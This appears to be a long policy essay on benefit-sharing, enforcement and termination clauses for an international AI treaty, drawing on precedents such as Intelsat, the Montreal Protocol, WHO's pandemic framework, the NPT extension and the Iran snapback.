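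Britain then made sure that the problem wouldn't return. In February 2017 it changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, and the minister's statement to Parliament, by Duncan (2017), in *International Court of Justice*, refers to the Marshall Islands case. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* concludes that the change blocks any case about British nuclear weapons, even one brought by a country that Britain had attacked with them. (There is an exception if the other four recognised nuclear powers also take part, which is hard to imagine.)

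The Marshall Islands also sued the US in an American court. Judge McKeown wrote for the appeals court in *Republic of the Marsh. Is. v. United States* that American judges can't enforce Article VI because it doesn't take effect as domestic law by itself. The court also saw the claims as political questions that judges shouldn't decide, according to Justia's *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017).

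Even a victory in court might have achieved little. In 1986 the ICJ ruled against the US for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The Security Council is supposed to enforce such rulings, but the US vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply. An excluded state therefore needs a judge who can award it something of value without the leading state's help, which is why the model clause includes a deposit.

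### A strong duty that never took effect

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 shows that diplomats can write a precise benefit-sharing clause. The convention created a public company, the Enterprise, to mine the deep seabed for the benefit of all countries. Private miners had to sell the Enterprise the technology they used, on fair commercial terms, if it couldn't buy something equivalent on the open market. The duty applied until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Arbitrators could settle disputes over the terms, and a miner that refused to sell risked fines or the loss of its contract.

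This clause would do well on the questions above, but the states whose companies had the technology didn't want it. The US refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial states didn't join either. The 1994 agreement that set the Seabed Authority's voting rules also cancelled this duty, shortly before the convention took effect. Instead, the Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Seabed Authority could ask miners and their governments to cooperate, with full respect for intellectual property.

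Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined. The US still hasn't, although the change was largely meant to satisfy it. No miner ever had to sell anything under the original clause.

Developing countries could outvote the industrial states on the text of the convention, but they couldn't make those states ratify it. The US could likewise refuse to ratify an AI charter that forced it to hand over its training methods. Excluded states would probably do better to ask for a share of revenue or for working copies of models, since a leading state can provide either without losing its lead.

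### Duties that depend on payment

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries must phase out ozone-damaging chemicals, and richer countries must pay the extra cost through the protocol's fund. Article 5 links the two duties by recognising that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that can't comply because it has received too little of either can notify the secretariat. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members have met and decided what to do.

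This is weaker than a rule that cancels the developing country's duty, but it worked. Donors have refilled the fund every three years since the early 1990s, and the world has phased out almost all of the original chemicals. The link was only part of the reason. Substitutes were cheap, and some companies that made the old chemicals profited from selling the new ones. But donors also knew that China and India could undo much of the ozone layer's recovery if they kept making refrigerators with the old chemicals.

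Few excluded states could make a similar threat about AI. If the treaty released them from the ban on large training runs whenever the leading states missed a payment, Malawi would gain the right to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP but would still lack the chips, the electricity and the billions of dollars to do it. The threat would be stronger if a missed payment to Malawi also freed the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from any promise to withhold chips and equipment from other countries, because the leading states would then risk facing a real competitor.

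### Contracts with manufacturers

A treaty can also create duties for companies. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 2011 with its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a company that receives virus samples from WHO's laboratory network has to sign a contract promising something in return.

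WHO's model contract gives makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs six options, of which they must accept at least two. They can, for example, donate at least 10% of their vaccine output during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%. Disputes go to binding arbitration, but both sides still have to agree on the conditions. The model leaves liability and termination to be negotiated in each contract, so WHO's protection depends a lot on how well it negotiates.

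WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 signed agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, 2 with large diagnostics companies and 76 with research institutions. Contributions were optional for the research institutions, but 29 offered one. WHO reviews the manufacturers' contracts at least every four years. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay a yearly contribution. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework had collected $350 million and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

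The framework does bring in money, but only about $25 million a year. It hasn't yet had to deliver the promised vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since it began. The greatest risk to their delivery is probably that the manufacturers' own governments will block exports. In March 2021 India held back Covid vaccines that its largest manufacturer had agreed to supply to COVAX, the international vaccine programme, and didn't let those exports resume until November. The contract bound the company but not the Indian government. An AI company that promised Kenya ten years of access could be blocked in the same way if Washington repeated its order of June 2026.

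### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO's members are now trying to extend this approach to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, has a more ambitious target. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to 20% of its output, with at least 10% as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. But a company that doesn't participate owes nothing. If companies with half of the world's production took part and met the target, WHO would get 10% of the total supply, at least half of it for free.

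The agreement is much weaker between governments. In the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), states go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing. The mechanism for promoting compliance must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Technology transfer happens "as mutually agreed", so whoever holds the technology can refuse.

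The agreement also left the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and it can't open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year. The September round ended without consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*), as did the November round. Members now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

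Much of the dispute is about when a company has to commit. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries want to keep pathogen samples and raw data under national control and have users accept binding duties early. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. More than 80 states have submitted draft standard contracts.

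*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in September that the EU opposes standard contracts. The EU and the developing countries may be closer than that suggests, because Buder finds binding contracts in both proposals. The EU mainly objects to imposing full duties on every user from the earliest stage of research, which it thinks would slow research and drive companies to avoid the system.

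Companies may still be able to avoid it by getting a pathogen's genetic sequence from another source. At the November round, Pakistan replied that having a sequence somewhere isn't the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, speaking for the African countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

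Developing countries were wise to block signature until the benefit terms are ready, because they would otherwise have promised their samples in return for terms that others could delay forever. The drawback is that they have gone 18 months without an agreement. Excluded states could use the same rule in an AI treaty by refusing to let the ban on frontier training take effect before the benefit fund receives its first deposit. But delay would hurt them more than it hurts the countries that supply viruses, because those countries have new samples to offer after new outbreaks, while the leading states may need other countries less every year.

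### What "Intelsat for AGI" would pay

Forethought's draft treaty would give non-members in good standing a fraction of the profits and let them buy access to the models that the project chose to release. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty and to give others "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing but doesn't quantify the other benefits.

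Suppose the project made a profit of $100 billion and paid all of it out. Half of the reserved 10%, or $5 billion, would be split equally among countries, so each of 190 countries would get about $26 million. The other $5 billion would be split in proportion to population, or about 61 cents for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

| Country | People | Equal part | Population part | Total per person |
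|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $26 million | $6,000 | $2,600 |
| Malawi | 22 million | $26 million | $13 million | $1.80 |
| Kenya | 57 million | $26 million | $35 million | $1.07 |
| India | 1.46 billion | $26 million | $890 million | $0.63 |

The US would receive $52 billion for its 52%, or about $150 per American, which is more than 200 times what each Indian would get. The equal part would be a very large sum for Tuvalu but would make little difference to India.

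These sums wouldn't compensate anyone for giving up frontier AI, but the profits from AGI could be far larger. The project would have to earn about $16 trillion, roughly a seventh of the world economy, for the population part alone to pay everyone $100 a year. A monopoly on machines that can do almost all useful work could conceivably earn that much. But the benefit would become important only when the project was too powerful for anyone to force it to pay.

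The draft doesn't require the project to pay out its profits. Dividends aren't on the draft's list of major decisions, so the US could apparently use its simple majority to reinvest everything. It could also shift profits to American companies. For example, giving them discounts worth $40 billion would cut a $100 billion profit to $60 billion. The US would lose about $21 billion in dividends, but its companies would gain $40 billion. The countries in good standing would receive $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

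A levy on revenue is harder to avoid in this way. If the project had revenue of $300 billion, a 3% levy would raise $9 billion, and the same discounts would reduce that by only $1.2 billion. A levy on chips would be even harder to avoid, because inspectors would be counting the chips anyway. Raising $9 billion from five million chips would require a levy of $1,800 per chip each year. The leading states would owe this even in years without a profit, so they would probably insist on a lower rate.

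### Who decides on good standing

A country keeps these benefits only while it is in good standing. Forethought's draft requires that the country has "verifiably" respected the limit on training runs and hasn't carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against a member. Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes a two-thirds vote, so the US can block the decision with its 52% of the vote.

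The conditions are reasonable in principle, since nobody wants to pay a government that is attacking the project, but they leave a lot open. "Verifiably" may mean a country has to prove its innocence. "Aggressive action" could cover a naval incident, a seized company or perhaps a hostile tariff. The draft doesn't provide for a hearing, an appeal or a smaller penalty for a smaller offence.

A country that loses its standing also loses all AI-related trade with the members, which could hurt much more than losing the payment. Kenya would receive about $61 million a year in the example above. If AI services came to support 5% of its economy of roughly $130 billion, losing access to them would put $6.5 billion at risk, about 100 times the payment. An arrangement meant to oblige the leading states to share benefits would then give them leverage over Kenya. They might never have to cut Kenya off,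 because a government that knows its standing is up for review will be careful how it votes at the UN.

A fairer charter would make good standing the default and list the few offences that can end it. An independent panel would decide whether a country had committed one, and the country could keep trading until the panel ruled. The penalty would be proportionate to the offence and end when the offence did. Payments would go into a separate account during the case. If the country lost, the money shouldn't go to the members who accused it, because they would then profit from convicting it. An aid agency could instead spend it on hospitals or schools in that country.

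### How much goodwill each device needs

Ways of delivering benefits differ in how easily a leading state can stop them and in what recipients keep if it does.

| Device | How a leading state can stop it | What the recipients keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Don't vote the money | Earlier payments |
| Levy collected at source | Repeal the levy or order companies not to pay | Whatever the fund has collected |
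| Money in escrow | Refuse to refill the deposit | The deposit |
| Contract with arbitration | Forbid the company to deliver | A claim for damages |
| Duties that lapse if payment stops | Accept that the others are free too | Their freedom, if they can use it |
| Model access that can't be withdrawn | Withhold newer models | The models already delivered |

A pledge depends on a government's willingness to pay each year, and the US stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund in 2017. A levy continues unless a government acts to stop it, which is politically harder than doing nothing. For example, the UN's carbon-credit scheme automatically gave 2% of most new credits to the Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. The fund raised about $200 million this way without asking any parliament for money. But most of this income disappeared when the price of credits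 collapsed in 2011 and 2012, so a levy should be charged on something that won't suddenly lose its value.

Money in escrow is safer where the leading state can't reach it. In 2022 European governments froze roughly €200 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, most of it held in Belgium, so even a great power can lose control of money it keeps abroad. The leading states will therefore want the deposit held in a friendly country. A deposit in dollars would be a poor choice, because the US can block most large dollar payments. The fund could hold several currencies, in banks in at least three countries that don't depend on the same leading state.

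Collecting an arbitration award from a powerful state can take many years. In 2014 former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won a $50 billion award against Russia, and more than ten years later they were still trying to collect it. An AI charter should let the arbitrators pay awards directly from the deposit. Otherwise an excluded state could win its case and then spend a decade looking for American government property to seize.

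### Access that can't be withdrawn

The last mechanism in the table relies least on goodwill. A leading state would deliver a model once, on chips in the recipient's territory, and could not switch it off afterwards. Publishing a model's weights already makes withdrawal impossible, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Chips with guarantee processors and the baseline rules that Petrie and colleagues describe could in principle keep the model running while keeping its weights encrypted and preventing anyone from changing it.

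The hardware has to prevent the leading state from cutting off the recipient and the recipient from stealing the weights. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designs the processor for another bloc's chips could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips. They cite long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The leading state could therefore promise permanent access while secretly keeping the ability to end it.

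They suggest several defences. Rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other, and a party other than the manufacturer could test each processor. Each customer would also get a random selection of the finished devices, so that nobody could send altered ones to a particular country. This is cheap and would help small states a lot. If Malawi's devices came from the same pool as Germany's, the US couldn't sabotage Malawi's without risking that Germany would find the fault.

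The recipient is harder to protect against, because its government can keep the chips in its own laboratory for years. If it extracted the weights from a single device, every other country's copy would be exposed too. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips are also enough to break the rules on how people use or retrain a model, though doing so on a large scale takes more of them.

A model is also useless without enough chips to run it, a cost that treaty drafters tend to forget. Suppose 1% of Malawi's 22 million people used the model at the same moment, and a server with eight chips could handle 500 of them. The country would need 440 servers, or about 3,500 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $140 million, about three and a half years of Malawi's payout in the earlier example, and electricity would add to that. The chips would also wear out, and the leading state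 could refuse to sell replacements. Even access that can't be withdrawn may therefore last only five or six years unless the treaty covers spare parts.

The risk of misuse is the strongest argument against giving other states their own copies of a frontier model. A government could use its copy to spy on its opponents, and no one abroad could switch it off. Testers might also discover, a year after delivery, that the model can help to design a biological weapon. The leading states can fix a model that runs in their own data centres the same day, but they couldn't recall the copies they had delivered.

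The charter could reduce this risk by covering only models that had been on public sale for a year, so that many people had already looked for dangerous abilities. It could also let the leading states withdraw a dangerous model if they first delivered a safer one that did equally well on an agreed set of tests. The chips would accept the exchange only with signatures from both the supplier and a majority of the recipients. A leading state couldn't use this rule to punish Kenya by leaving it without a model. However, the recipients could refuse a necessary exchange, and if no equally good replacement existed, the dangerous model would stay in use.

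None of this is available yet, since guarantee processors probably won't be common in data centres before the 2030s. Until then, a leading state can offer a permanent copy of a model only if it would accept that copy being stolen. That rules out the best models but leaves older ones that could still run a tax office or help a nurse in a rural clinic.

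## Setting the conditions under which the arrangement ends

Even a good benefit charter lasts only as long as its treaty, so the treaty's designers have to decide how the arrangement can end and what its members will still owe each other afterwards. They can use one or more of four devices.

| Device | Who can invoke it | What happens the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Nobody needs to | All rights and duties end, unless the members have agreed to renew them |
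| Scheduled review | Whoever has the votes to change the terms | The old terms continue, unless the members have agreed on new ones |
| Termination trigger | Any member that can prove the breach or event | The arrangement ends, or a leading state loses its privileges, without a new decision |
| Right to withdraw | Each state, for itself | The notice period begins, and once it is over only the leaver's rights and duties end |

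A treaty with an expiry date lapses unless states agree to renew it, so the states that want to keep it have to win over the others, and excluded states can ask for something in return. A review leaves the treaty in force unless states agree to change it, so the states that want a change have to do the persuading. A leading state that likes the current terms can therefore agree to frequent reviews at little risk.

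### Who loses when the treaty ends

If a closed AI arrangement simply ended, the leading states would keep their chips, models and trained staff, and their duties would end at once. The excluded states would regain the right to build frontier AI, but they would need years to make use of it.

Suppose a leading state earns an extra $40 billion a year because the treaty bars others from competing, and its payments and other duties under the treaty cost it $15 billion a year. If the treaty ends, the state saves the $15 billion immediately. Its competitors need three years to build comparable models, so until then it also keeps the $40 billion. By the end of the third year it is $45 billion better off than it would have been under the treaty. After that it is worse off by $25 billion a year, so it doesn't fall behind overall for almost five years. The threat of ending the treaty would therefore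 do little to deter a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within five years.

The arrangement is much stronger if a breach ends the leading state's privileges but not its duties. The state would lose its permission for large training runs, its priority in buying chips and the other states' promise not to compete. It would still have to admit inspectors, respect the limit on training and pay the $15 billion. A state that had lost its privileges for good would have little reason to go on paying, so it should be able to regain them by repairing the breach.

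If any duties are meant to outlast the treaty, the treaty has to say so. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty releases its members from further performance unless they have agreed otherwise. US law already requires lasting duties when the country exports nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons. The buyer must accept safeguards on reactors and fuel for as long as it has them, even after the supply agreement expires. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device, the US can demand the goods back.

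Excluded states have nothing comparable to reclaim, so they need control over some of the leading state's assets before a dispute begins.

| Asset | What has to be in place beforehand | What the leading state keeps anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A deposit abroad that others can draw on without its signature | Everything it hasn't deposited |
| Models | Working copies that other states can run themselves | Its own copies |
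| Chips | Licences that lapse unless other states renew them | Chips that work without a licence |
| Future chip supply | Contracts that let suppliers stop after a breach | Its existing chips and factories |
| Knowledge of how to train models | Nothing would work | All of it |

The leading state has to accept these measures while it still wants something from the other states. Without them, a clause that keeps the leading state's duties in force gives the excluded states little more than a legal argument.

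### How Intelsat replaced its first terms

Intelsat is the best example of a dominant state giving up power on a timetable it had accepted in advance. The US started with 61% of the votes in 1964, and it could have built a satellite system alone. COMSAT, the company Congress had created to build one, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the treaty existed.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US still agreed to renegotiate. The US wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that would win over developing countries, and it needed other governments to provide radio frequencies and allow ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They asked instead for influence at a later date, because everyone expected the American lead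 to shrink. The US cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to make promises about the future in exchange for control over them. Its negotiators also wanted the first terms to last as long as possible.

The 1964 Intelsat agreement, as printed by the UK Foreign Office, set a timetable for replacing its own terms. Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the US had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members would try to bring the permanent terms into force by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to give every member a chance to influence general policy. But the old terms would apply until the new ones took effect, so the US lost nothing from delay.

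Talks began in February 1969. The members based their draft on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late, by which time the US had kept its majority for eight and a half years.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), limited any one governor to 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their share of the votes. The US alone could block the first route but needed three other governors to block the second, whereas under the 1964 terms nothing could pass without its support. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the system within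 six years, and members got a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

This was a real loss of power for the US, but it depended on the US expecting its lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to make the same trade over AI if it expects its dominance to grow. The US seems quite likely to expect this, since a state can use its best models to develop better ones.

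### What survived Intelsat's privatisation

Competition ended Intelsat's near-monopoly. Gleason, an American telecommunications official, said in 1997 that Intelsat's structure had become hard to sustain because private companies could provide the same services. By 2000 more than 200 commercial communications satellites were in geostationary orbit, and only 19 of them belonged to Intelsat (Katkin, 2005, *Communication Breakdown*). That year Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise. Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in 2001, and investors bought them for $5 billion in 2005.

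Many developing countries feared losing service or paying more for it. The members therefore kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company continued to serve every country without discrimination. Katkin expected the company's commitments to poor countries to survive even a bankruptcy, and thought the threat to global connections was remote.

The 2020 bankruptcy exposed how little ITSO could do to enforce those commitments. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) says that the company set ITSO's funding well below what their contract required. ITSO began a formal dispute in late 2019, but says that the bankruptcy prevented a final ruling. It had to borrow from some of its member states to keep operating. From July 2025 the company paid ITSO in monthly instalments, which made planning even harder. This is only ITSO's side of the dispute, but the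 arrangement had a clear weakness. The company's duties outlasted the old Intelsat, but ITSO had to enforce them with no satellites of its own and a budget that depended on the company.

The members did keep a claim to one valuable asset, the orbital positions and radio frequencies they had originally made available. In 2007 they approved an amendment to protect these if the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt, but it did not take effect until January 2017. Excluded states in an AI arrangement should settle such claims before the leading states or their companies take over the data centres, because a ten-year delay would be far too long.

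### What non-nuclear states got in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Italy, West Germany and several other countries didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority vote would bind every member.

The nuclear powers wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and some other non-nuclear states preferred repeated 25-year periods, which would have pressed the nuclear powers to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. But the non-nuclear states' bargaining position was weaker than it looked, because if the treaty had collapsed, the nuclear powers would have kept their weapons and the non-nuclear states would have had to worry about their neighbours building some. Most non-nuclear states wanted the treaty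 to last for their own safety.

When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the treaty had 178 members, so 90 could decide. Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for an indefinite extension. On 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote, together with three things for the non-nuclear states:

- Members would hold preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, and the conferences would continue every five years.
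- They adopted a list of objectives, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
- A resolution sponsored by the US, Britain and Russia called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both countries stopped testing in 1996, and states signed a test ban that September. The ban has never taken effect because the US, China and several other countries that must ratify it haven't done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiators have made almost no progress on bomb material. A conference on the Middle East planned for 2012 didn't take place, and the treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without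 an agreed document.

The non-nuclear states got more meetings and helped to bring about the test ban, but they gave the nuclear powers a decision they needed in return for promises that carried no penalty if broken. Repeated 25-year periods might not have achieved much more, because the threat to let the treaty lapse would have been just as unattractive each time. The conference had to decide on the whole treaty at once, whereas an AI treaty could put an expiry date only on the leading states' privileges and keep the safety limits permanently in force. Excluded states could then refuse a renewal without freeing anyone to build more dangerous models.

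### How the Iran deal got around the veto

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The US and its European allies worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions. The negotiators therefore let any state in the deal notify the Security Council of a serious breach. The earlier sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the relief (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep the relief, and none could veto their return.

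Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (Mishra, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*, 2025). A week later, Russia and China proposed a delay and lost by nine votes to four, with two abstentions (FDD, *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September.

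Iran, Russia and China say that the snapback was invalid. They argue that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure, but Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) notes that the relevant paragraph of the Council's resolution contains only the notification and the 30-day period. They also argue that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had failed to meet their own obligations and had restored national sanctions (Security Council Report, 2025). Russia's UN ambassador told journalists that there would be "two parallel realities" (The National, 2025). Three months later, Russia and China still rejected the sanctions (Iran International, *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*, 2025).

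The US had already tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. According to an Iranian letter quoted by Iran International, 13 of the Council's 15 members denied that the US notification was valid. The Council took no action, and when the US announced that the sanctions were back, almost nobody applied them.

The reversed vote worked in 2025 in that no veto could stop it. But sanctions depend on many governments and companies carrying them out, and China, which buys most of Iran's oil, didn't accept that it had to. An AI trigger should therefore depend on as few governments as possible. Its text should also specify who may invoke it, whether a state in breach may do so, and which steps must come first.

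The states behind the snapback were also much stronger than its target. Excluded states could use the same reversed vote against a leading state, but only if something the leading state needs would lapse without a vote to continue it.

### How the AI drafts would end

Forethought's draft for "Intelsat for AGI" borrows the idea of temporary terms. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI being developed, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI exists.

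The draft doesn't specify who appoints this committee. Its appointment isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US could apparently choose the experts with its 52% of the votes. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee recognised it, the deadline would be 2035, but it would remain 2045 if the committee kept finding some useful task that people still did more cheaply.

The draft also has no default for a missed deadline. If the temporary terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the US would keep its 52% of the votes. If they lapsed, it would keep the data centres on its territory and whatever models it could run, and it could train new ones without anyone's approval. Either outcome suits the US better than a compromise that reduces its power. A better default would give the US a reason to finish the talks on time by cutting its share of the votes to 40% from the day after the deadline until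 permanent terms took effect.

There is no withdrawal clause either. Under the Vienna Convention, members normally can't leave such a treaty unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. This rule might deter a government that cares about legality from leaving, but it doesn't settle what a departing state would owe. Intelsat's 1964 agreement let a member leave on three months' notice but required it to pay what it already owed and a share of future costs from contracts already signed.

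The treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date and is much stricter about withdrawal. A state may leave with 12 months' notice if it decides extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must move its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other states may still take "protective actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

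This is the most extreme form of the principle that privileges end while duties continue. It would probably bind Brazil. But if the US wanted to leave to build superintelligence, it would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, and the others would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. The withdrawal article also doesn't remove a departing state from the Council during the notice period. Since the Council decides by consensus, the US could reject every proposed destination for its chips.

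Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as kill switches that the US and China could use on each other's chips, licences that several states must renew, and data centres located in third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft includes none of these, although it would need at least one to stop a leading state without a war.

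One of the two draft treaties provides for a review conference every three years. All members can attend, but only the Council can change the text. Neither draft lets excluded states end the arrangement without the leading states' votes.

### A sample trigger

A trigger for the board with 16 constituencies could protect members against losing access to frontier models. It would have three parts:

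1. Every day, the institution sends the same 1,000 test questions to each frontier model that a leading state's companies sell at home. It sends them once from inside that state and once from every other member. An unanswered question counts as wrong. The event occurs if a member's score is at least 10 percentage points below the domestic score on 14 days out of 30.
2. Three people decide whether the test results have an innocent explanation, such as a damaged cable. The institution draws them by lot from a list of 30 that the members approved before the treaty took effect. None may come from a leading state or from the member that lost access. If they don't rule within ten days, the test results stand.
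3. Thirty days later, the leading state's approvals for large training runs lapse and the member receives compensation from the deposit. The leading state's duties continue. Only 11 of the 16 constituencies can stop this by voting to excuse it, and the leading states have no vote. The state may apply for new approvals after 90 days of normal scores.

If a model gets 80% of the questions right, random variation will rarely make the two scores differ by more than about 4 points, so a gap of 10 points on 14 days would not be bad luck. But each part could fail in other ways:

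- The test could miss a breach. A company might recognise the questions and answer them well while it gives ordinary users in that country a weaker model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests. The test also ignores models that a leading state keeps for its own government. It would have missed the American order of June 2026 too, because Anthropic switched the two models off at home as well as abroad.
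- The panel could make the wrong decision. A leading state could threaten its members' governments, and the member that lost access could slow down its own connection to provoke a finding. Honest faults would be common as well. If each of 190 members had a 1% chance per year of a fault that looked like a cut-off, at least one would occur in 85% of years. A panel that was too strict would punish leading states for these, and one that was too lenient would excuse real breaches.
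- The penalty might not take effect or might not be enough. A leading state could buy the 11 votes it needs to be excused. It could also reject the finding, as Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions on Iran, and continue training if its chips work without the approvals. During a war it might even accept the full penalty, because cutting off an enemy's ally could be worth more to it than a few months of training.
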